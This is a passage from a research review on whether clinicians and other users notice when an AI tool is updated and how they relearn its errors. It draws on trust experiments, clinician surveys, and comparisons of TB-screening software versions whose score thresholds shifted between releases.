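Participants reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. Their answers depended mostly on how accurate the two searches had seemed, while differences in speed and in the number of results had no reliable effect. The mistake is understandable, because a harder photograph can make the same model look worse. A doctor could similarly mistake a real change in the tool for a run of difficult patients.

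Participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, without knowing which was which. The average ratings were 34 for the new model and 18 for the old one, on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants' own performance improved less clearly. They found 63% of true matches with the new model, up from 56% with the old one, but about 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. When there was no true match, they declared a false one 25% of the time with the old model and 28% with the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

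Suspecting a change didn't make people more careful. Those who thought the model had switched and those who thought it hadn't made about the same number of comparisons and spent about the same amount of time on them.

The experiment is better evidence about noticing changes than about outdated mental models. Participants had only eight searches, and the model could switch at any time, so they had little time to form habits that an update could disrupt. A clinician who has used a tool for a year has a much better baseline, but nobody asks her after each patient whether the software seems different.

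### Announcing an update

The word "updated" can raise users' trust in an AI by itself, so telling them about an update may not be the simple remedy it seems. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge whether an AI had correctly labelled pictures. Half saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as cats and circles. Others were obscure or made up, so participants had no good way of knowing whether the label was right. The researchers gave them no feedback.

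The AI was 80% accurate on the first ten pictures, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten. Before the last ten, one group read that the AI's underlying model had been updated. Three other groups each read one of the following: an apology, a denial of responsibility or a promise to do better. A fifth group read nothing.

While the AI's advice was less accurate, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. By the end, people who had read the update notice trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read no notice, although both groups had seen equally accurate advice. Some recovery in trust was justified because the AI had improved, but the notice raised trust above its starting level even though the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the start.

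A hospital's release notes would probably have a weaker effect, because the message in the experiment also acknowledged that the AI had lost people's trust and expressed a hope of regaining it. Only 30 people read the message in each half of the study, and the researchers didn't test the more dangerous case, in which a notice announces an update and the tool gets worse.

Participants judged the AI on unfamiliar pictures partly by how it did on familiar ones. If it had just labelled a familiar picture correctly, their odds of accepting its next label for an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. Pareek and colleagues point out that this shortcut works only if the AI's accuracy is similar on both kinds of picture. A doctor who judges a tool this way could be misled by an update that improves it on cases she can easily check but makes it worse on those she can't.

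An update can also change the reasons a tool displays for its advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated this effect by keeping the advice the same. Participants judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous, with an AI that gave its prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. The three new models gave the same predictions as the old one would have. One highlighted the same two features as the old model, another usually kept one of them, and the third usually kept neither.

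Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, especially those who had understood the old ones, but there was no reliable change in how often their final answers matched the AI's. The researchers repeated the experiment with loan applications, a subject on which ordinary people have more views of their own. Participants' reported trust and satisfaction then depended on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. For example, an AI might switch from citing the month an applicant opened a first credit account to citing the applicant's credit score. The researchers again found no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice.

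The advice was equally good whichever explanation people saw, so they were not wrong to keep following it. But the loan result suggests that a satisfaction survey is a poor way to find out whether users have adapted to an update, because people's opinion of the tool can change while their use of it stays the same.

Wang and Yin built the first 15 mushroom tasks around just three patterns in the AI's reasoning, then asked participants three questions about those patterns. Only 98 of the 361 answered all three correctly, so many people had no accurate mental model that the update could make outdated. Short experiments like these may therefore underestimate how much an update disrupts people who have used a tool daily for a year.

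### Showing people both versions

Another way to explain an update is to let people compare the versions. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 online participants watched a software agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They corrected its moves and then received an updated agent. The researchers warned them that updates could make the agent better or worse. Most participants then watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep.

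One group saw the old and new agents on the board they had just used to correct the old one. A second group saw them on the board where the agents' scores differed most, and a third saw them on a random board. A control group read only that the agent had been updated, then continued automatically with the new version.

When the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, participants made the right choice 42.0% of the time if they saw the familiar board and 72.7% of the time if they saw the board with the biggest difference. The familiar board did help people judge how the agents performed on that board, and they also rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

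A doctor who tries a new version on a few patients she knows well may be making the same kind of check. If the new version makes its errors on other patients, its results on these few will falsely reassure her. For the readmission tool, a useful demonstration would use cases of elderly patients for whom the two versions give different predictions.

The comparison with medicine is limited because these participants had caused the updates with their own corrections, which gave them a reason to expect improvement, whereas clinicians rarely train the tools they use. Expecting improvement was also reasonable, since 65% of the updates in the control group improved the agent's average performance across the boards.

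*Assessing Policy Updates* cites earlier research, mentioned in the first section, on users who keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. A search for the title in its reference list finds no such paper, so that claim should carry no weight. The grid experiment supports a narrower claim, that people often fail to recognise a harmful update when they see it only in a familiar setting.

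### How quickly beliefs follow feedback

When a tool's pattern of errors changes, users have to learn the new one from feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much each piece of feedback changes a user's beliefs in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their paper is the original analysis of the 240-person, 7,200-trial experiment from the first section. The AI was not updated during the experiment, and its accuracy stayed fixed within each task.

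The researchers compared participants with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a user starts out believing that the AI is right with probability *p*₀, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier cases. After seeing the AI succeed *c* times and fail *f* times, the ideal learner believes:

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

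Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher tended to begin the next one 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at checking grammar is a poor predictor of its accuracy at planning trips.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long an outdated belief could last. Suppose the doctor in the readmission example believes that the tool is right for 99% of elderly patients, as firmly as if this belief came from 100 cases. After the update, the tool is right for 90% of them. She will start checking elderly patients once her estimate falls to 95%. On average, an ideal learner would need to see about 80 more elderly patients to reach that estimate. Someone who adjusted their estimate half as much after each patient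 would need about 224.

Most of the delay comes from treating experience with the old version as if it still applied. If she gave that experience the weight of only 10 cases, she would need about 8 patients as an ideal learner and about 22 as the slower one. So even a notice with no information about where the errors had moved could speed up relearning a great deal if it led her to discount what she knew. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, however, the notice raised trust. Participants in the belief study carried over expectations even between plainly different tasks, so there is little reason to assume that people would discount old experience between two versions of the same tool, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

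The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues suggests that learning was slow on average because many reported beliefs did not change, while a smaller number moved almost as far as they should have. After a trial, 67.3% of reported beliefs stayed the same. The average movement was 0.49 of the ideal amount across all reports, but 0.95 among those that changed.

The researchers don't conclude that people are nearly ideal learners once they start changing their reports, because selecting only the reports that changed skews the estimate. Some people may also have changed their beliefs slightly without changing their reports.

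People were more likely to change their reports when the feedback was further from what they expected. This is encouraging for the doctor in the example, because an error is a big surprise to someone who expects the tool to be right 99% of the time. She might revise her belief sharply after the first error, long before the 224th patient, but only if she sees the error and recognises it as one.

### Relearning in a hospital

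None of the experiments described here changed the version of a tool that clinicians were using. The closest is *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), in which doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions with help from a simulated AI that stayed the same throughout. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI.

When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Medical training evidently didn't stop trust from affecting how they used the AI's advice. But these were small groups of doctors recruited online, and they learned the correct answer moments after each decision.

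How relearning would go in a hospital can therefore only be inferred. Delayed outcomes should slow it down. If the readmission doctor discharges four elderly patients a week, she would need 20 weeks to see the ideal learner's 80 patients and more than a year to see the slower learner's 224. Waiting for the outcomes would add more weeks. If the developer updates the tool twice a year, its errors might shift again before she has caught up.

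Clinicians never learn some outcomes, for instance because a discharged patient returns to a different hospital. Missing feedback also makes under-reliance especially hard to correct. A doctor who overrides a tool and treats the patient differently may never learn what would have happened if she had followed it, whereas participants in the belief study found out whether the AI had been right even when they had chosen not to use it. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that led to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

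Rare errors are another obstacle to noticing a change. After the readmission update, the tool is wrong for one elderly patient in ten, which is a lot for a medical product. A doctor still has a 35% chance of seeing no errors in the first ten elderly patients, and a 4% chance of seeing none in the first 30. If the new error rate were one in 100, about three out of four doctors would see no errors in their first 30 elderly patients and would have good reason to think that nothing had changed.

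Expertise could make clinicians faster or slower to relearn a tool after an update. A radiologist can look at a scan and see that the software has marked a harmless shadow, without waiting months for an outcome, so she may relearn an image-reading tool faster than an online worker could. This advantage is smallest in the cases she finds difficult, where she most needs the tool. Long experience with the old version may also make her belief firmer, like a large *S* in the formula. The most experienced users could therefore be the quickest to spot an absurd output but still take the longest to give up a general belief about where the tool is reliable.

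A team that shares a tool has many more chances to notice a change than any one member does. Suppose the tool makes a visible error for one patient in 50, and ten doctors each see five patients a day. Together they see about one error a day, but each doctor sees one only about every ten working days. If they tell each other about these errors, they could recognise the new pattern within a couple of weeks. Otherwise, each doctor sees an occasional mistake and has little reason to connect it with anyone else's. A colleague's assurance that the tool is reliable for elderly patients, or a protocol to the same effect, could then persuade a doctor that the error she saw was a fluke.

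## What studies of clinicians show about how they learn an AI tool

Surveys, interviews and simulated-use studies give some idea of how much clinicians know about their AI tools, where that knowledge comes from and whether they revise it. Nearly all of them cover one version of a tool at one point in time, so they provide little direct evidence of what happens to clinicians' beliefs after an update.

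### What clinicians know about their tools

A Dutch study comes closest to testing clinicians' mental models. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) studied 20 physicians from seven hospitals, nearly all of them radiologists or trainees. The physicians used an AI tool that marks nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on lung CT scans and estimates whether each one is malignant. They answered 11 questions about what the tool could and could not do, five on finding nodules and six on predicting cancer. They could answer yes, no or "I do not know", which scored zero.

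Before any training, physicians scored an average of 5.7 out of 11, close to the 5.5 expected from flipping a coin for every question. But the score doesn't separate physicians who held false beliefs from those who admitted they didn't know, and only the first group would be likely to trust the tool in the wrong places.

The physicians then took a tutorial built around three scans, which showed obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules that the tool had missed. Their average score rose to 8.6. Half also answered four questions about the tool and received feedback, but this made no significant difference. Using the tool on seven more scans made no significant difference either. Ewals and colleagues take this as a sign of how much onboarding matters, since the physicians learned nothing measurable from use alone. But seven scans are very few, and the published protocol has no step at which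 the physicians learned whether the tool had been right.

The study can't show whether knowing more about the tool changed how physicians relied on it, because every physician took a tutorial and there was no untrained group for comparison. The two kinds of tutorial led to similar knowledge and similar use of the tool, which would be expected whether or not knowledge affects reliance. After seeing the AI's findings, the physicians changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of the cancer risk in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. Their advice was correct in 100 assessments with the tool and 94 without it.

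A hospital could reuse a questionnaire like this after an update by rewriting the answer key for the new version. A physician who still believed what the tutorial had taught her would miss each question whose answer the update had reversed. Eleven general questions describe an error boundary only crudely, but they would reveal some outdated beliefs.

Clinicians can also trust one kind of output more than another. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff who read X-rays in two Danish emergency departments. The departments' AI tool draws a red box around a suspected fracture. Fifty-four staff agreed that they felt more confident in their own assessment when the tool found a fracture. Only 32 agreed that they felt more confident ruling out a fracture when it found none, and 21 disagreed.

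Jul and colleagues find this surprising, because developers usually design such tools to avoid missing fractures even if that means more false alarms. A negative result should then be the more dependable one. But the staff may not have been wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 23% of patients have a fracture and that the tool is right for 90% of patients with a fracture and 90% of those without:

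| Result | Chance that the result is right | Doctor's estimate before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture found | 73% | 23% | 50 points |
| No fracture found | 97% | 77% | 20 points |

The negative result is more reliable, but the positive result adds more to what the doctor already knew. The survey asked about gains in confidence, so the answers don't show whether the staff misjudged the tool.

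They also can't be tied to one version. Jul and colleagues give the installed software as version 2.4, but name version 2.1.1 when they report how long results took to appear. The tool had improved during the two years the hospital spent introducing it, so some respondents may have formed their opinions on an earlier release. The paper also cites the developer's announcement of version 2.6, which the developer says focuses on "confidently identifying negative exams". If that version does make negative results more dependable, staff who have learned to discount them will rely on it too little.

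Clinicians form some beliefs about AI before they have used a tool. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. Of these, 35 had never used AI in clinical practice. Three-quarters of all respondents said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% said they would for critically ill ones.

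An AI tool's errors need not fall mostly on the sickest patients. It is reasonable to want more evidence where mistakes would do more harm. But a clinician who assumes that severity predicts the tool's errors would check its advice most carefully for the sickest patients, even if an update had shifted most of the errors to stable ones.

### Trusting a tool and following it

Most of what researchers know about clinicians' trust in AI comes from asking clinicians. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of these used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and only six checked whether people's trust matched how often the AI was right. Some used more than one method.

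In 28 of the 57 studies, clinicians reported more trust or more willingness to use the AI, while 11 found that trust matched the tool's competence. Ten studies described over-reliance, but the review cites only two for under-reliance and two for a collapse of trust after clinicians saw errors. After an update, the new version's first visible mistakes could put clinicians off the tool even if it had improved.

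Reported trust can be a poor guide to what people do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients. Each description came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct.

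Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations, though this counts some answers not given in time as rejections. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected everything. Their judgement therefore helped, but far less than one might expect from their trust ratings.

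The experiment was a little like an unannounced update, because the first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong. On the first wrong one, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 in one of the two groups before participants had received any feedback on it, so something about the recommendation must have looked wrong to them. This supports the idea that clinicians can catch some errors by considering whether the advice makes medical sense. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted that recommendation.

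Participants showed little sign of getting better with practice at judging which recommendations to trust. The gap between their trust in correct and wrong recommendations did not reliably widen over the 21 cases, despite feedback after each one. There may have been little to learn, however, because the AI's errors followed a fixed sequence rather than a rule about which patients it misjudged. Participants who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next, but Choudhury and colleagues caution that this could reflect a person's usual way of answering rather than an impression carried over from the previous case.

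The 50% figure shouldn't be applied to a real ward. Participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their professional licences for the researchers, and most were nurses judging diagnoses they would not normally make alone. The AI was also wrong more often than it was right, and no hospital would keep using such a tool for long. The finding that a clinician can doubt a recommendation and still accept it probably does carry over.

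### Where the beliefs come from

Clinicians' confidence in a tool can grow a lot while the tool barely changes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, a private provider. Clinicians could press a button in the patient's record to send the visit details to GPT-4, which returned advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Between February and the end of September 2024, use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. In interviews, staff recalled being sceptical at first, and some had feared the AI would replace them. Their confidence grew with training and support from colleagues.

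The researchers also credit "usability improvements over time", which could mean the tool changed too. They write that the only change during those eight months was a new option in September, which gave clinicians feedback on their notes. It accounted for 248 of 75,519 uses, so it can't explain the rise in confidence. The article identifies the language model only as GPT-4, so changes by its supplier can't be ruled out. On this evidence, the rise came mostly from the clinicians and the support around them.

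Greater confidence doesn't mean that clinicians had a more accurate mental model. They rated only 31% of the AI's answers. They gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up, but the study did not test whether the approved answers were correct. The interviews show that some users had learned specific weaknesses. For example, the AI recommended medicines not available in Kenya and could mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Its advice on fluids for dehydrated patients sometimes differed from the national protocol.

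Knowing to set aside the tool's advice on fluids is useful, but an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Obong'o and colleagues recommend aligning the tool with Kenyan guidelines. After an update that did this, a clinician who still set aside that advice would be relying on the tool too little.

Clinicians often first hear about a tool from colleagues. Several nurses in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* first heard about language models from younger staff, in one case over lunch. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a study from Singapore, one doctor spoke of a "herd effect", and another remembered hearing that the AI had caught a collapsed lung and that the patient had received care. Hearing such a story can make a doctor more willing to use a tool, but she doesn't learn from it which cases the tool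 misses.

In *Artificial intelligence in psychiatric care and education*, another study from Singapore, staff often found colleagues who had tried a tool more persuasive than official communications. They shared prompts and lists of "dos and don'ts", and one psychiatrist valued having a peer sit down with you and take screenshots. If this holds elsewhere, staff would often trust colleagues' tips more than a hospital's notice about an update, and they would still have screenshots of the old version on their phones.

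Written advice on an AI tool can come from one enthusiastic colleague. When a group of American dental clinics introduced software that annotates X-rays, a "champion" at the pilot site wrote a guide for colleagues on how and why to use it, according to *Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care*. Such a guide probably helps more than a manual because it fits the local routine. But the software company can't correct a guide it doesn't know about, and the champion may have left by the time the software changes.

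Users of note-writing software pass on advice too. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed posts from 162 discussions in medical communities on Reddit, though they could not verify that the contributors were clinicians. One contributor said informatics experts within the team had taught everyone how to get good results. Another had found that one product's copy button garbled the formatting, while selecting the text by hand did not. Tricks like these spread easily, and people may keep using them after a fix has made them unnecessary.

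The nearest evidence on what happens when new staff arrive concerns a tool without AI. *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange* covers CareWeb, a system in Indiana for viewing patients' records from other hospitals. Most of the interviewees who had trained in the state first encountered it during residency, and one supervisor often had to remind trainees to check it. Another doctor said residents more often encouraged its use. A doctor at one community hospital thought some colleagues were still asking a coordinator for records because they didn't know about the exchange, which had existed for more than 25 years.

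Induction training after an update would reach only some of the people who need it, since junior staff also teach senior staff, and some people may not be taught at all. These studies recorded encouragement, practical tips and success stories, but none followed a belief about a tool's errors from one person to another or from one shift to the next. It is plausible that a nurse could learn an old version's error boundary on her first day, but these studies did not observe this.

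### Whether clinicians notice a faulty model

If nobody warns clinicians about a bad update, they have to notice the problem themselves. A trial published in JAMA tested a similar situation, using models that researchers had deliberately made faulty. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. An AI model assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

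Some of the models were reasonably accurate. Others had a built-in bias, such as giving a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see the AI's ratings with explanations and 231 to see the ratings alone. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

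Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop. Some diagnosed pneumonia even when the patient didn't have it and the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

The bias towards older patients makes the trial a useful parallel to the readmission example. The trial suggests that displaying the tool's reasoning would not be enough to alert the doctor. But the trial did not include an update. Each clinician also saw only six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), so they had little chance to spot a pattern.

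Explanations also seem to add little in another experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction brought it to 88.5%, a further rise that was not statistically significant.

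Half of the Dutch radiologists could see a description of each nodule, including its size and edges, beside the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Some noticed that the AI gave different estimates for nodules with similar descriptions, and this group's trust fell significantly. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the drop may have been appropriate, since the model may well have been inconsistent.

Two expert radiologists had written the descriptions by hand, although the participants believed that the AI had produced them. The physicians had therefore noticed a mismatch between the estimates and features they could check for themselves, without learning anything about how the model reasoned. A radiologist might catch a bad update in the same way if the updated tool's outputs visibly contradicted each other. However, although the physicians who saw the descriptions lost trust in the AI, they did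 not differ significantly from the others in how often they changed their assessments.

### Whether clinicians notice an update

Physicians sometimes notice that a tool has changed when the change is visible in the text it produces. Shah, Crowell and colleagues interviewed 22 Stanford physicians for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), a study of software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation. The product had changed between the end of the pilot and the interviews. Several physicians had noticed that the drafts were now more formal. One said that the software repeated diagnoses less often, and another said that it had become a little better at grouping information by problem.

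All of these are changes in style or layout, which a physician can see by reading a note. Accuracy was a frequent complaint in the same interviews, where 28 of the 33 comments on it were negative, but none of the reported improvements concerned which facts the software tended to get wrong. Such a change would be much harder to see. If the new version left out a symptom more often, a physician would have to remember the conversation well enough to notice the omission.

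Changes in appearance can still matter. One contributor in the Reddit study wrote that the vendor's recent formatting changes had made a product unusable for them, while another thought the vendor's adjustments had left the notes reasonably well formatted. These users at least knew they had to adapt. An update that changes the content but not the layout gives them no such cue and may do more harm.

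Some clinicians don't realise that a tool uses AI. In the first round of tests for *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool*, four primary-care physicians tried an alert about the risk of opioid overdose and did not at first notice that it was AI-driven. An FAQ document made the alert's purpose clear to them, but some worried that they would have no time to read the document during a clinic visit.

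A larger survey had similar results. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, 77 of 149 clinicians said they never used AI in the clinic. After a tutorial with examples of clinical AI, 113 said they used it at least sometimes, 41 more than before. Some had probably been using AI without thinking of it as AI, though the tutorial may also have broadened their idea of what counts. A clinician who doesn't know that a program contains a model has little reason to wonder whether someone has retrained it.

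People can also believe that a tool has stayed the same. Some participants in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, had observed that their hospital's tools had performed consistently since the hospital first validated them. They still wanted continual checks. Their impression may well have been correct, but the experiments with lay users suggest that people can be poor at telling whether a model has changed.

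Researchers do not appear to have surveyed clinicians about which version of a tool they use, or whether anyone told them when it last changed. So nobody knows how many clinicians have kept using a tool unaware that it had been updated.

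## Comparisons of successive versions of medical imaging AI

Several research groups have run the old and new versions of a commercial imaging product on the same stored scans. These studies do not measure what clinicians believed or did, but they can show whether a belief that was accurate for the old version would also be accurate for the new one. For some products, it clearly would not be.

### Tuberculosis scores that changed their meaning

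Many countries with high rates of tuberculosis (TB) have too few radiologists to read every chest X-ray, so some screening programmes use software instead. The software scores each X-ray for signs of TB, and the programme sends everyone above a chosen threshold for a laboratory sputum test. Two measures of the software's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with TB whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without TB whom it does not flag.

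Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two versions each of CAD4TB and qXR on 12,890 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Laboratory testing had found TB in 4,308 of the people X-rayed. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, did the same with INSIGHT CXR, using X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB. CAD4TB and qXR score X-rays from 0 to 100, and INSIGHT CXR scores them from 0 to 1.

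| Update | AUROC | Median score without TB | Median score with TB | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 6 to 7 | 0.823 to 0.903 | 53 to 9.6 | 81 to 97.2 | 62 to 50 |
| qXR 2 to 3 | 0.872 to 0.906 | 28.8 to 12 | 91.5 to 89 | 61 to 60 |
| INSIGHT CXR 3.1 to 3.9 | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.217 to 0.480 |

All three products got better at ranking patients, but in two of them the meaning of a given score changed. On CAD4TB version 6, nearly everyone with TB scored above 48. On version 7, about one in ten scored below 50. A doctor who had learned that a score in the high 40s practically ruled out TB would therefore be wrong after the update. On INSIGHT CXR, by contrast, the median score of people without TB rose above 0.50, the product's default threshold, so a score that had been unusually high for them became typical.

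The qXR update caused much less trouble. At a threshold of 50, its sensitivity was 93.0% before the update and 92.5% after, not a statistically significant difference. In the researchers' model of a screening programme, the share of people spared a laboratory test rose from 50.9% to 57.8%. Staff could have kept their threshold and benefited from the better version. But they could not have known this from the version number, which also went up by one in the CAD4TB update.

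AUROC cannot detect a change in a tool's scoring scale, because it depends only on the order in which the tool ranks patients. If a developer halved every CAD4TB score, the AUROC would stay the same and rank-based compatibility would be a perfect 1, but a programme with a threshold of 60 would no longer flag anyone.

### A threshold is a belief in written form

A protocol might require a sputum test for everyone who scores above 60. Whoever chose that threshold believed that few people with TB would score lower, and that enough of those scoring higher would have TB to justify the tests. The threshold therefore reflects beliefs about the tool that an update can make outdated.

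A doctor who trusts a tool may still hesitate over an odd-looking case, whereas a programme without a radiologist applies its written threshold to every patient. However, changing that one number corrects the whole programme's practice at once, if somebody knows that it needs changing.

The counts that Codlin and colleagues report for INSIGHT CXR show what happens when a programme doesn't change its threshold after an update. In the first column below, the programme uses the old version with a threshold chosen to find about 90% of people with TB. In the second, it installs the new version and keeps the same threshold. In the third, it adjusts the threshold to restore the original sensitivity.

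| | Old version, threshold 0.217 | New version, threshold 0.217 | New version, threshold 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sent for a laboratory test | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |
| People with TB found | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| People with TB missed | 27 | 10 | 27 |
| People without TB sent for a test | 1,315 | 1,868 | 1,380 |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |

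At the old threshold, the new version flags 570 more people for testing, an increase of 36%, and finds 17 more people with TB. That is about 34 extra tests for each extra patient found, compared with about six tests per patient with the old version. The new version flags at least 553 people without TB whom the old version did not flag, so the compatibility score is 0.60 or lower.

A programme with money and laboratory capacity to spare might accept the extra tests to find the 17 patients. But nobody chose that trade, and Codlin and colleagues warn that the extra tests could overwhelm a laboratory. Staff would also see a smaller share of tests come back positive, 13% instead of 16%, and might conclude that the software had got worse. The numbers could differ in ordinary screening, because most people in this collection had X-rays that a radiologist had already judged suspicious.

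Adjusting the threshold solves the problem, but the update then brings little improvement. The new version finds the same number of people with TB as the old one but requires 65 more tests, and the difference in specificity is not statistically significant. Its higher AUROC comes mostly from thresholds at which the software would find only 25% to 75% of people with TB, which few screening programmes would accept.

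With CAD4TB, keeping the old threshold has the opposite effect. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a programme moves from version 6 to version 7 but keeps the threshold at 60. Sensitivity falls from 92% to 88%, while the share of people spared a laboratory test rises from 43% to 55%. Across their 12,890 X-rays, that would mean about 1,500 fewer tests and about 170 more people with TB missed. Specificity, calculated from the same figures, rises from about 61% to about 77%.

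An update that makes the software flag fewer people is probably more dangerous than one that makes it flag more. Laboratory staff notice a large increase in samples within days. When the software flags fewer people, the programme's costs fall and a higher share of tests are positive, both of which look like success. The people the software misses go home without a test, so they don't appear in the programme's results.

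### Three versions at the same threshold

*CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three successive versions of CAD4TB on chest X-rays of 9,912 residents of a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. The residents were X-rayed at a mobile screening camp, and 99 proved to have TB. Scores changed more between versions than in the other comparisons, although the AUROCs were almost the same.

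| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Sent for a sputum test at threshold 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| People with TB missed at threshold 40, out of 99 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Threshold closest to a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

If a programme had kept its threshold at 40 through both updates, its sputum tests would have risen from about 2,700 to 4,550 after the first and fallen to about 1,020 after the second. Staff who had concluded from the first update that new versions flag more people would have wrongly expected the second to do the same.

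A more careful programme might have chosen a threshold of 47 for version 6, to match the radiologist. At that threshold, version 6 missed 17 of the 99 people with TB. Version 7 missed 33 at a threshold of 40, so it would have missed at least as many at 47. If the programme had kept its threshold after the update, its missed cases would have roughly doubled, or more, even though it had chosen the threshold by a sensible method and the product's AUROC had not fallen.

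These figures are based on only 99 patients. The researchers collected sputum only from people with symptoms, an abnormal X-ray or a raised version 5 score, so they would have missed TB in anyone else. Neither problem could explain a fourfold difference in how many people two versions flag for testing, since that count doesn't depend on laboratory results.

A new threshold that works in one place may not work in another. In Dhaka, the CAD4TB threshold for 90% sensitivity fell by 12 points between versions 6 and 7. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (2025), Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues tested the same two versions on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had TB. There the threshold fell by 31 points, from 52 to 21, so subtracting the same number from the old threshold would not have worked for both programmes.

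The benefit of the update also varied by location. AUROC rose by 0.08 in Dhaka and by 0.04 in South Africa and Lesotho, but the gain of 0.01 in KwaZulu-Natal was not statistically significant. A finding that version 7 is more accurate applies to the patients it was tested on, so a programme that screens different people may gain very little from the update and still have to choose a new threshold.

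Setting a new threshold can take considerable work. Codlin and colleagues describe two methods. A programme can screen people without the software for a while to collect the data it needs, as a research unit of the World Health Organization recommends, or it can adjust the threshold step by step while using the software. Programmes may have to repeat this with each release, and CAD4TB gets a new version every year. Running the new version on stored X-rays, as Fehr and colleagues did, takes less work, but it can still leave the software's accuracy uncertain. Their study screened nearly 10,000 people and found only 99 with TB, so the 95% confidence interval for version 7's sensitivity at its new threshold is wide, from 70.5% to 87.2%.

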